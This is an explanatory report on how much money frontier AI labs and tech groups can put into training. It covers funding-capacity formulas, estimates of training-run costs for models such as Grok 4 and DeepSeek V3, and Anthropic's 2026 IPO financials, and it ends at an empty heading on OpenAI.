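# How much money frontier AI training can draw on, by company and by country

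## What money can pay for frontier AI training?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A company trains one by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the numbers inside the model until it performs well. The final training run produces the released version, but the company first uses computing for experiments, trial runs and generating training data. Research compute is all of this computing, including the final run. Running the finished model to answer users takes more computing, called inference, and the cost of inference is called the serving cost.

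Research compute at the frontier costs billions of dollars a year. Standalone labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, whose main business is their own AI models, must get that money from customers, investors and lenders. Technology groups such as Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Tencent can also take it from their older businesses. A company's funding capacity is the most it could spend on research compute in a year while meeting its other obligations.

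Companies do not publish how much money they can draw on for frontier AI training, so outsiders have to estimate it from figures that vary in reliability. Auditors have checked some of these figures, but others come from company statements, documents leaked to the press or outside estimates. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI companies' finances, rates its entries "Confident" or "Likely" and warns readers not to treat any single one as completely reliable.

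### Renting chips and owning them

Epoch AI notes that many model developers rent most of their computing from cloud companies instead of building data centres. This rent is a running cost, which the lab pays as the capacity becomes available and records as an expense in the same period.

Chips and data centres that a company buys count as capital expenditure, or capex, because they last for years. The cash leaves when the company pays, but accountants spread the cost over the years it expects to use the asset. Each year's share is called depreciation. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if its assumed life is four years. If the company assumes eight years instead, the yearly expense halves and reported profit rises, even though the chip and its price are the same. The big American tech companies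 write off their servers over five to six years, according to Mint's *Big Tech's spending spree is about far more than capex* (2026). Depreciation starts only when an asset enters service, so a half-built data centre has used up cash but does not yet add to depreciation. This is one reason Alphabet's audited accounts for 2025 show $91.4 billion of capex but only $21.1 billion of depreciation.

The difference matters when comparing a lab with a group. Suppose a company buys 100,000 of Rajgopal's chips. It pays $4 billion in the first year and nothing more for the chips themselves after that, but reports $1 billion of depreciation in each of four years. Suppose a cloud company would rent out the same chips for $2 billion a year, including the building, electricity and its own profit. Comparing the owner's capex with the tenant's rent would suggest that the owner did twice as much computing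 as the tenant in the first year and none in the second, even though both had the same chips throughout.

Labs that rent computing capacity can't always stop paying for it when they no longer need it. Anthropic owes minimum sums to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity, while either side can end its contract with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic also paid much more for flexible short-term capacity than for capacity under its multi-year contracts, and it named $5 billion of short-term capacity as a primary driver of its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

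A lab can also use an arrangement between renting and owning, in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to the lab. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes deals like this where the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The lab doesn't borrow the money or need a large sum upfront, but it owes rent for years.

### From revenue to cash

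The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007) compares an income statement to a set of stairs. At the top is revenue, the money a company earned from sales over a period. (A revenue run rate is a recent month's or quarter's revenue multiplied up to a year. For a fast-growing lab, it can be far above what the lab has yet earned in any twelve months.) Subtracting the cost of producing what the company sold, which for a lab is mostly serving cost, leaves gross profit. Gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. Subtracting operating expenses, meaning research, sales and marketing, and administration, then leaves operating profit. Adjusting for interest, tax and changes in the value of investments gives the net profit or loss.

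A lab's gross margin excludes the cost of developing its models. Anthropic books model development as research expense, as OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) points out, so a lab can have a high gross margin and still lose money. Research expense covers more than research compute. It includes researchers' pay and, at companies with other businesses, work unrelated to frontier models. Alphabet's includes engineers' salaries, depreciation, energy and consultants' fees for new and existing products.

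Net profit or loss can be the least informative measure of what a lab can spend on training. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of it came from a rise in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Hindustan Times. Convertible notes are loans that investors can swap for shares. The notes become more valuable when the lab does, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though the lab has paid no cash.

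A company's ability to pay for training depends more on its cash than on its profit. Operating cash flow is the cash that ordinary business brings in. Accountants calculate it by starting with profit and adding back expenses that took no cash, such as wear on equipment. A profitable company can still run short of cash, according to FINRA's *Using Financial Statements to Evaluate Investment Opportunities*. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet had a net profit of $26.2 billion but a free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion, according to company figures in IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Anthropic had an operating loss in the first half of 2026 but, by OnlyCFO's reading of the filing, a free cash flow of plus $3.4 billion.

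Low free cash flow is poor evidence that a company cannot afford training, because free cash flow is what remains after the company has paid for its research compute. A lab that spends all its spare money on experiments will have no free cash flow.

All of these are flows, or amounts per quarter or per year. Cash in hand (bank balances plus securities that a company can sell quickly) is a stock, an amount on one date that can be spent only once. Purchase commitments, which are contracts to pay for future computing, chips or data centres, can also be mistaken for yearly spending because headlines give the total over many years. Anthropic's commitments came to $895.4 billion in November 2026, of which $70 billion fell due within twelve months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

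### A formula for one year

Put together, these terms give a simple estimate:

> **Funding capacity** = revenue − serving cost − other running costs except research compute − debt payments and unavoidable investment + the part of cash in hand usable this year + new outside money

Every term is cash paid or received within one year. Depreciation is not deducted, because a chip's cost already counts when the company pays for it. Share-based pay is also left out because it isn't cash.

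The cost of serving models has to include free users, though the published accounts may record that cost under another heading. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost Anthropic up to $640 million in the first half of 2026, on top of the cost of serving paying customers. Other running costs are salaries (including researchers'), marketing, administration, tax, and the fees a lab pays cloud companies for reselling its models. Serving and research are hard to separate. Anthropic manages its computing as one shared pool, and a chip that serves customers during the day could run experiments at night.

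Debt payments include both interest and repayment. Unavoidable investment is harder to determine. Rajgopal uses the term "maintenance capex" for the spending needed to keep a business where it is. He takes the idea from Warren Buffett's 1986 shareholder letter, and Buffett admitted that one can only estimate this spending. Unavoidable investment includes replacement servers for existing users but not chips for research, since those chips are part of what the formula is meant to measure.

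Converting cash in hand into a yearly amount requires judging how much the company must keep in reserve and how many years the rest has to last. New outside money means cash the company itself raises by selling shares or borrowing. When employees sell their shares to investors, which Epoch AI records as a secondary round, the company receives nothing. A chip-leasing deal like the Broadcom one also brings in no cash. It spreads the cost over later years, and the rent counts as spending when it falls due.

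Now take an invented standalone lab, Larkfield, which rents all its chips. In one year it earns $20 billion in revenue and spends $8 billion on serving, so its gross margin is 60%. Researchers' pay costs $3 billion, and sales, partner fees and administration another $2 billion. It spends $5 billion on research compute. Operating profit is $2 billion. Interest takes $0.5 billion, offices and network equipment another $0.5 billion, and old losses cancel the tax bill, which leaves a free cash flow of $1 billion. (Larkfield owns so little that depreciation can be ignored.)

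Without the research compute, the business would have generated $6 billion in cash (20 − 8 − 5 − 1). An outsider can reach the same figure by adding the $5 billion of research compute back to the $1 billion of free cash flow. If Larkfield had loans to repay, the repayments would have to be subtracted from the $6 billion.

Larkfield also holds $16 billion in cash. It wants to keep $4 billion in reserve and make the rest last three years, so it can use $4 billion a year. Investors are willing to put in $10 billion this year. Larkfield's funding capacity this year is then $6 billion + $4 billion + $10 billion, or $20 billion.

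### What it spends, what it could spend, what others would lend

Three different answers to "how much can Larkfield put into training?" are now on the table, and each is correct for a different question.

Larkfield currently spends $5 billion on research compute. This figure is useful for judging what the company is developing today, but not what it could do if a rival pulled ahead.

Larkfield's own-cash capacity is $10 billion, which is the $6 billion from the business plus the $4 billion from the bank. It could spend this much without raising money from investors.

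With outside money, Larkfield could spend up to $20 billion in one year. Half of that depends on the confidence of investors or lenders, which can disappear within a quarter. If the new $10 billion is a loan at 6%, Larkfield also owes $0.6 billion a year in interest before it repays any principal. The single-year maximum is a poor guide to what a lab can sustain. If Larkfield spent to its limit for three years, borrowing only in the first, and its business did not grow, its spare cash would be gone in the fourth year and it could spend only about $5.4 billion.

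Press reports often confuse these amounts. For example, they describe a $10 billion funding round as a "$10 billion training budget", although some of the money may go to salaries or remain unspent until the year after next.

### The same lab inside an advertising group

Suppose Larkfield belongs to a group with a large advertising business. Advertising brings in $100 billion a year and costs $60 billion to run, including tax. Debt payments and upkeep of the business's servers take another $15 billion, leaving $25 billion. The group also has $60 billion in cash of its own. It keeps half in reserve and spends the other half over three years, which adds $10 billion a year. Because lenders can be repaid from the advertising income, the group can borrow $30 billion in a year, while Larkfield alone could borrow $10 billion.

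| US$ billion, one year (invented) | Larkfield alone | Larkfield in the group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 20 | 120 |
| Serving cost | −8 | −8 |
| Other running costs except research compute | −5 | −65 |
| Debt payments and unavoidable investment | −1 | −16 |
| Usable cash in hand | +4 | +14 |
| *Own-cash capacity* | *10* | *45* |
| New outside money | +10 | +30 |
| **Funding capacity** | **20** | **75** |
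| Current research compute | 5 | 5 |

The laboratory has the same staff, customers, chips and current spending in both columns, but the amount of money it can draw on differs. Real corporate groups work roughly like this. Advertising, for example, is the largest source of Alphabet's operating cash, and the company books its shared AI research at group level instead of charging it to search or cloud.

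The group's $75 billion is a ceiling, though, and the group has more reasons than the lab to spend less than its ceiling. Free cash flow also funds dividends and share buybacks, as Mint points out. The formula does not deduct these because they are not debts, but shareholders expect them. If the group pays out $10 billion a year and will not cut it, the ceiling drops to $65 billion. Other divisions also compete for the money. A group with a cloud business may buy chips mainly to rent to customers, and it cannot train its own models on those chips while customers are using them.

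The group's advantage is greatest in a bad year. Suppose Larkfield's revenue and serving cost both halve, with revenue falling to $10 billion. On its own, Larkfield would get nothing from its business. If investors also withdrew, it would have $4 billion of usable cash to cover $5 billion of research compute, and would have to cut its research or draw on its reserve. The group would lose the same $6 billion but could still spend $39 billion without borrowing.

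## What does it cost to develop a frontier model?

The invented lab Larkfield spent $5 billion a year on research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about as much in 2024, and that only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of released models. Most published figures for what a model "cost to train" cover only the final run. Outsiders can estimate that cost from facts such as how many chips ran and for how long, but companies rarely disclose anything about the earlier experiments.

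### Pricing a final training run

The simplest way to estimate the cost is to assume the lab rents its chips. The cost is then the number of chips, times the hours they ran, times the hourly rent per chip. Analysts usually count in hours of Nvidia's H100 chip, at about $2 an hour.

Take Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours, and assumes a rent of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour:

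> 246 million H100-hours × about $2 = about $490 million

The other method treats the lab as an owner and counts only the value its chips lose during the run, plus electricity. This is the amortised cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, use a formula that comes to this:

> Hardware cost of a run ≈ value of one chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

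A chip worth $40,000 at the start of a run, including its share of the server and the network, costs the run about $1.50 an hour. That is $40,000 times 0.32, the yearly rate at which a chip loses value as better ones come out, divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. For Grok 4, Epoch AI adds 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, or roughly $40 million. Epoch AI's version of the owner's method also gives a total of $490 million.

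That agreement is only weak evidence that the total is right, because both calculations start from the same 246 million chip-hours. Epoch AI derived the chip-hours largely from xAI's public statements, which Epoch calls vague. The methods also don't always agree. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices gave costs about twice as high on average across the models they studied. They expect the rental method to overestimate because large labs own their chips or negotiate private rates.

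OpenAI revealed neither how many chips it used to train GPT-4.5 nor how long they ran, so Epoch AI estimated both, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. It estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, though all three inputs are unlikely to be low, or high, at once. Values near the middle give around $400 million.

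An estimate can also start from the number of arithmetic operations in the run, known as FLOP, which depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of training data. Dividing this number by a chip's speed gives chip-hours, but chips in a training run reach only a fraction of their rated speed, called utilisation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for most of the training of Chinese models.

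In one test of this approach, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas to the published size and training data of DeepSeek's V3 model and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek had reported. It predicted a cost of $2.9 million. DeepSeek's figure was higher, at $5.6 million, mostly because DeepSeek assumed a higher price for computing.

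### The billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most training compute at the time of its release. The amortised cost of a final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The most expensive run was for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at $40 million. At that growth rate, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

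They also estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the amortised cost of the training run, because the run used only a few months of the chips' working life. The upfront cost is now much higher. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

The forecast now looks somewhat high for the runs that outsiders can see. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the most expensive known run up to July 2026. By then the record was about ten times GPT-4's cost, or several hundred million dollars at 2023 prices. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have brought it to about eighteen times GPT-4's cost. But the database has cost estimates for only some models, so it could be missing a more expensive run.

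Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a faster rate, with training costs rising 3.5-fold a year and training compute fivefold. Compute grows faster than cost because a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. The compute trend covers the five largest language models at each date since 2020, so it averages in the rapid growth before GPT-4. Since GPT-4, the record in Poleg's chart has only about doubled each year. Extending the 3.5-fold rate from GPT-4's $40 million gives nearly $5 billion by January 2027, far above any published estimate for a single run.

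Industry statements have also been a poor guide to training costs. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that developers were likely to spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. Anthropic later told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train (quoted in Willison 2025). Amodei was talking about the industry's largest runs, which don't always produce the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

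### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

The best-known training cost, $5.576 million for the Chinese lab DeepSeek's V3, is also one of the lowest. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) bases this figure on 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The H800 matches the H100's peak speed but has slower memory and slower links between chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100s for similar or worse performance.

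There is no good reason to doubt the $5.576 million, since independent formulas came close to the reported hours, but it covers very little. According to DeepSeek's report, it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data" (an ablation experiment removes one part of a design to see whether it mattered). It also excludes the cost of V2, an earlier model on which DeepSeek had tried out two of V3's main design features. It omits salaries, and it counts a notional rent of $2 rather than the price of the 2,048-chip cluster.

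The oddest line is for post-training, the stage in which a lab refines a model that has already learned from a huge mass of text. DeepSeek lists 5,000 chip-hours for it, worth $10,000. It could be so cheap partly because DeepSeek trained V3 to imitate reasoning by one of its R1 models. V3's total doesn't include the cost of developing R1.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. At $2 an hour, that is about $4 million, less than DeepSeek's figure for V3. OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, a year in which it expected to spend about $9 billion on research compute. A rival without OpenAI's existing knowledge could not have built the model for $4 million.

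### Final runs as a share of research compute

Cottier and colleagues assumed that all the computing for a model, including experiments and failed attempts, was 1.2 to 4 times the amount used in its final training run. They based that range on what was known about GPT-3, two other models of its generation, and Meta's computing infrastructure. More recent evidence points to a higher multiple, at least for a company's research as a whole.

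Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute cost nearly $7 billion in 2024, with $1.8 billion going to inference and about $5 billion to research compute. The estimate is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and that reached the press. Epoch AI also estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced up to the end of March 2025, a cutoff that allows for the delay between training and release. It put the total at roughly $500 million, or 9.6% of spending on research compute, with GPT-4.5 probably the largest item.

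Part of the $5 billion is a guess, because the documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over an unspecified number of years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which means the $1 billion charge represented $2 billion of actual spending. If the $1 billion was all of that spending, research compute totaled $4 billion and final runs took about 12% of it. If the period was four years, research compute totaled $7 billion and the share was about 7%. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year, but none of these uncertainties would bring the share close to half.

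One company's spending in one year might not be typical. Two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute in the documents for their January 2026 share listings in Hong Kong. MiniMax spent $141 million from October 2024 to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million from July 2024 to June 2025 (converted at 7.2 yuan to the dollar). Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models that each company released over a year starting one quarter later. They estimated the costs from FLOP and tested how much the results varied by repeating the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation and for chip prices between $1.50 and $3 an hour. Final training runs accounted for an estimated 22.6% of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

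MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a model that generates video. Denain and Wu estimate that its final training run cost $18 million, with a wide 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million because MiniMax published little about the model. This one model could therefore have used from 4% to 36% of the company's research compute. They consider $18 million reasonable because the Hailuo products brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. They acknowledge that this lower share is an underestimate, because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts the research behind Hailuo in the total.

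The totals may be too low, which would make both MiniMax's 22.6% share and Z.ai's share too high. A separate Epoch AI table puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for January to September 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for those nine months and the previous quarter combined. Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside computing providers, not the hardware it owns.

These are all shares of cost. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, with more failed jobs and more waiting, so final runs account for a larger share of computation than of cost.

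These shares mean that yearly research compute cost about ten times as much as final training runs at OpenAI, eight times as much at Z.ai and four times as much at MiniMax. These ratios aren't exactly comparable with the older range of 1.2 to 4, because a company's yearly total also includes basic research and models that it never releases. The yearly total is still the better measure for judging who can pay, since a lab can't fund only the experiments that will turn out to matter. Followers may be able to skip some experiments by learning from the leaders, an idea that fits MiniMax's lower ratio but not Z.ai's.

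### Why GPT-5 needed a smaller run than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Yet according to Epoch AI, GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did.

The explanation lies in the balance between the two stages of training. Until 2024, labs typically spent about a hundred times as much computing on pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge mass of text, as on post-training. Then researchers found ways to make post-training far more productive by training models to reason through problems before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques could match a model's earlier performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a run with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training gives way to one with $20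 million and $2 million. (The $200 million is a round number for the sake of the example. In a footnote, Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 only slightly below Grok 4's $500 million.)

Applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 might have produced a still better one. OpenAI has not published its reasons for not doing this, but Epoch AI infers that it lacked the time and the spare computing. Post-training on this scale takes a lot of trial and error, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and somebody has to design the practice problems. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding.

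The final run in that illustration costs $180 million less, but OpenAI's spending on research compute rose by about $4 billion in the same period, more than twenty times the saving. Anyone tracking only the final runs would have wrongly concluded that developing models at OpenAI was getting cheaper.

Post-training can also raise the cost of a final run. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI used ten times as much compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3 on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching set goals. Epoch AI expected the same at OpenAI, and predicted that GPT-6, which has since come out, would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. It also noted that a lab can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and that it isn't obvious whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the larger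 model's.

### Research compute, inference and staff

Research compute was the largest expense at all three companies whose spending Epoch AI could break down. The table gives each item in millions of dollars and as a share of total expenses. The totals include share-based pay but exclude financing costs and changes in the value of financial instruments.

| US$ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sep 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–Jun 2025 |
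|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Research compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Inference | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), with other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | included above | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| **Total expenses** | **9,700** | **314** | **312** |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

The Chinese figures come from listing documents. Anthropic's come from press reports of its internal projections in December 2025, and Epoch AI worked out the inference cost from a reported gross margin of 40%. Anthropic's 2025 computing and infrastructure costs were $7.3 billion and its revenue was $4.6 billion, according to its later draft prospectus, as reported in The Tribune's *Anthropics confidential IPO filing reveals USD 80.7 billion H1 loss*. The earlier leaked figures imply computing costs of $6.8 billion, which is about 7% too low. This comparison checks only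 the total, not the split between research and inference.

Inference accounts for most of the difference between the columns. Anthropic had far more customers to serve, and its inference bill was nearly two-thirds the size of its research bill, while Z.ai's inference bill was a twentieth of its research bill. Staff costs are harder to compare. Cottier and colleagues attributed 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four well-known models to research staff, including their equity. That is a higher percentage than all staff accounted for at either Chinese company, but the estimates cover individual models from 2020 to 2023, when computing bills were much smaller.

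### The bill in 2026

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If it again divides its computing about evenly between research and inference, as it did in 2025, research compute would cost about $25 billion in 2026. Instapundit's *Hey, Big Spender* quotes a press report that OpenAI expects to spend just over $25 billion on model training in 2026 and $121 billion on research compute in 2028. This is weak support for the estimate because a blog is relaying a report of the company's own projections, and the quoted passage has training costs falling below "$100 million" in 2030, presumably a slip for $100 billion.

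According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its computing costs have been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic's filing for the first half of the year implies that about two-thirds of such spending goes to training, research and internal use.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Evidence |
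|---|---|---:|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | Leaked documents plus an assumption by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $9 billion | Leaked projection, used by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | 2026 | about $25 billion | Company projection, second-hand through Instapundit |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | Leaked projection, used by Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | Jan–Jun 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | Estimate by Tom's Hardware from the company's filing |
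| MiniMax | Oct 2024–Sep 2025 | $141 million | Company disclosure, through Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai | Jul 2024–Jun 2025 | $216 million | Company disclosure, through Denain and Wu |

No cost estimate for a single training run is as recent. The best-documented large estimate is still $490 million, for Grok 4. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) calls developing a cutting-edge model "a multi-billion-dollar proposition" that only five companies have been able to afford. That is plausible if it includes the research behind the model, but it is higher than any published estimate for a final training run.

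Short-notice rental prices for computing have also risen by more than 40% since February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh reports in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*. His figures imply a price of about $1.90 an hour for an H100, so the usual $2 estimate still holds for someone renting a few chips. But labs need large, secure blocks of capacity, which cost more. Google is reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 newer Nvidia chips, about twice the short-notice price. At twice the short-notice rate for an H100, the chip-hours used for Grok 4 would cost more than $900 million.

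## How much do the standalone American AI labs have to spend?

At their 2026 rates, Anthropic and OpenAI each spend about $25 billion a year on research compute. Anthropic's sales now roughly cover all its costs, including that compute. OpenAI's sales fall far short of its costs, and it expects to use about $45 billion of investors' money this year. Anthropic has about $250 billion in cash after selling shares in November 2026, while OpenAI's cash balance is not public.

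The evidence is much better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. OpenAI has filed its prospectus confidentially, so most of its figures come from leaks. A company must publish a prospectus with its accounts before selling shares to the American public, and Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter figures. US rules require an audit of the full-year accounts in a prospectus, but Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the 2026 figures are unaudited.

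### Anthropic's revenue and costs

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). It was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to an amended filing cited in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

| US$ billion | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating result |
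|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 0.04 | above revenue | – |
| 2024 | 0.39 | above revenue | −2.98 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | 7.3 | −8.06 |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 16.29 | 8.95 | −0.69 |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | 16.96 | 9.9 | −0.57 |
| *Jan–Sep 2026* | *33.24* | *18.8* | *−1.26* |

Until 2025, Anthropic spent more on computing than it earned. In the first half of 2026, computing cost a little over half of its revenue, and most of that spending went to developing models. For every $100 of revenue in that half, Anthropic spent about $15 on computing to serve paying customers and at least $36 on computing for training, research and its own use of Claude, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware. It spent about $20 more on sales, marketing and partner fees, including the computing for free users, and about $34 on everything else, such as salaries, share-based pay and administration. The total is slightly more than $100,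 so Anthropic made a small operating loss.

A year earlier, serving customers had used up $88 of every $100. The large improvement since then may partly reflect a shortage of chips. Tom's Hardware notes that customers wanted more computing than Anthropic had, which limited how much it could spend on serving them. Fees to partners, however, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of revenue in the first half, and each of the three keeps a cut.

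Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.72 in the third, because revenue rose 47% while the computing bill rose by more than three-quarters. The figure had been $0.40 in early 2025. The expensive short-term capacity accounted for $5 billion of the third-quarter bill, and Anthropic expects to buy more of it in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

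Anthropic's result for that quarter was a profit of $2.5 billion, a loss of $0.6 billion or a loss of $23.3 billion, depending on the definition. The $2.5 billion is "adjusted operating income", Anthropic's own measure, which leaves out share-based pay and some other items, probably including a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. The $0.6 billion is the operating loss. The $23.3 billion is the net loss, which consists mostly of changes in the value of convertible notes. Before the amended filing came out, Bloomberg had put the adjusted margin at 11% of revenue, according to the blog thezvi, but the filing gave 15%.

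### Does Anthropic's research pay for itself?

Anthropic's cash flow is a clearer measure of what it can spend than any of those results. By thezvi's reading of the filing, its operating cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion, despite an operating loss of $0.7 billion. Adding back the items that Anthropic leaves out of its adjusted figure turns the loss into a profit of about $1.5 billion. The company also earned more than $1 billion in interest on its cash (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). The remaining $1.3 billion or so of the difference probably comes from timing, such as customers paying in advance. Anthropic rents most of its computing, so its capital expenditure was only about $0.5 billion, which left free cash flow of $3.4 billion.

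Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on June 30 and $131.9 billion on September 30. The total it had raised since its founding stayed at $141.1 billion, so Anthropic paid its third-quarter bills, including $9.9 billion for computing, from sales and interest.

If about two-thirds of the computing went to research, as in the first half, research compute cost $6.5 billion in the quarter, or $26 billion a year. Because Anthropic broke even, the rest of the business must have generated about that much. Anthropic may have bought the short-term capacity mainly for customers, in which case both amounts would be smaller.

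Anthropic has only recently broken even, and doing so depends on growth. Its revenue rose 144% from the first quarter to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), growth might remain rapid, which would easily cover the computing that Anthropic has ordered, or demand for Claude Code and its other products might be near saturation. thezvi blames the slower quarter on a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, and expects a recovery after the release of Claude Opus 5.5.

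The one later figure doesn't point to saturation. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose by $10 billion in October to $81 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). Run rates are an unreliable guide, but this is a 14% increase in a month, which would compound to nearly 50% over three months. That is about as fast as growth in the third quarter, but slower than in the spring.

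Anthropic also depends on a few large customers. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the nine months to September, and that many customers have no long-term contract. Losing two or three of the largest could force the company to spend its reserves again.

### What the November share sale added

Reports of how much Anthropic raised in November range from $79.4 billion to $119.5 billion, depending on what they count. On November 18, Anthropic priced its sale of 956 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $79.4 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The banks running the sale used their full option to buy another 147 million shares from the company, which raised its proceeds to $91.6 billion, according to its closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026).

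Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors. Several of them also supply Anthropic with chips or computing. About $2 billion of the $119.5 billion total went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Anthropic received the remaining $117.6 billion, before the banks' fees and other expenses.

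This and the $131.9 billion from September give Anthropic about $250 billion, assuming it broke even again in October and November. Even before the sale, at the end of June, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with larger cash reserves than Anthropic, according to Understanding AI.

About three-quarters of this money came from two fundraisings in 2026. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, at a valuation of $965 billion, and the November sale brought in nearly twice as much. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by thezvi, calculated that Anthropic had spent only about $9 billion more than it took in over its whole history up to June.

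Anthropic wants to raise another $118 billion, and Muppidi and Hirsch take the sale as a sign of how aggressively it is spending. Its contracts support that reading. According to Asianet Newsable (2026), purchase commitments and leases worth $70.7 billion fall due in the twelve months from the end of September, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's computing in the third quarter cost about $40 billion at an annual rate, so the bill will rise by more than $30 billion within a year, whether or not revenue keeps up.

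### OpenAI's leaked accounts

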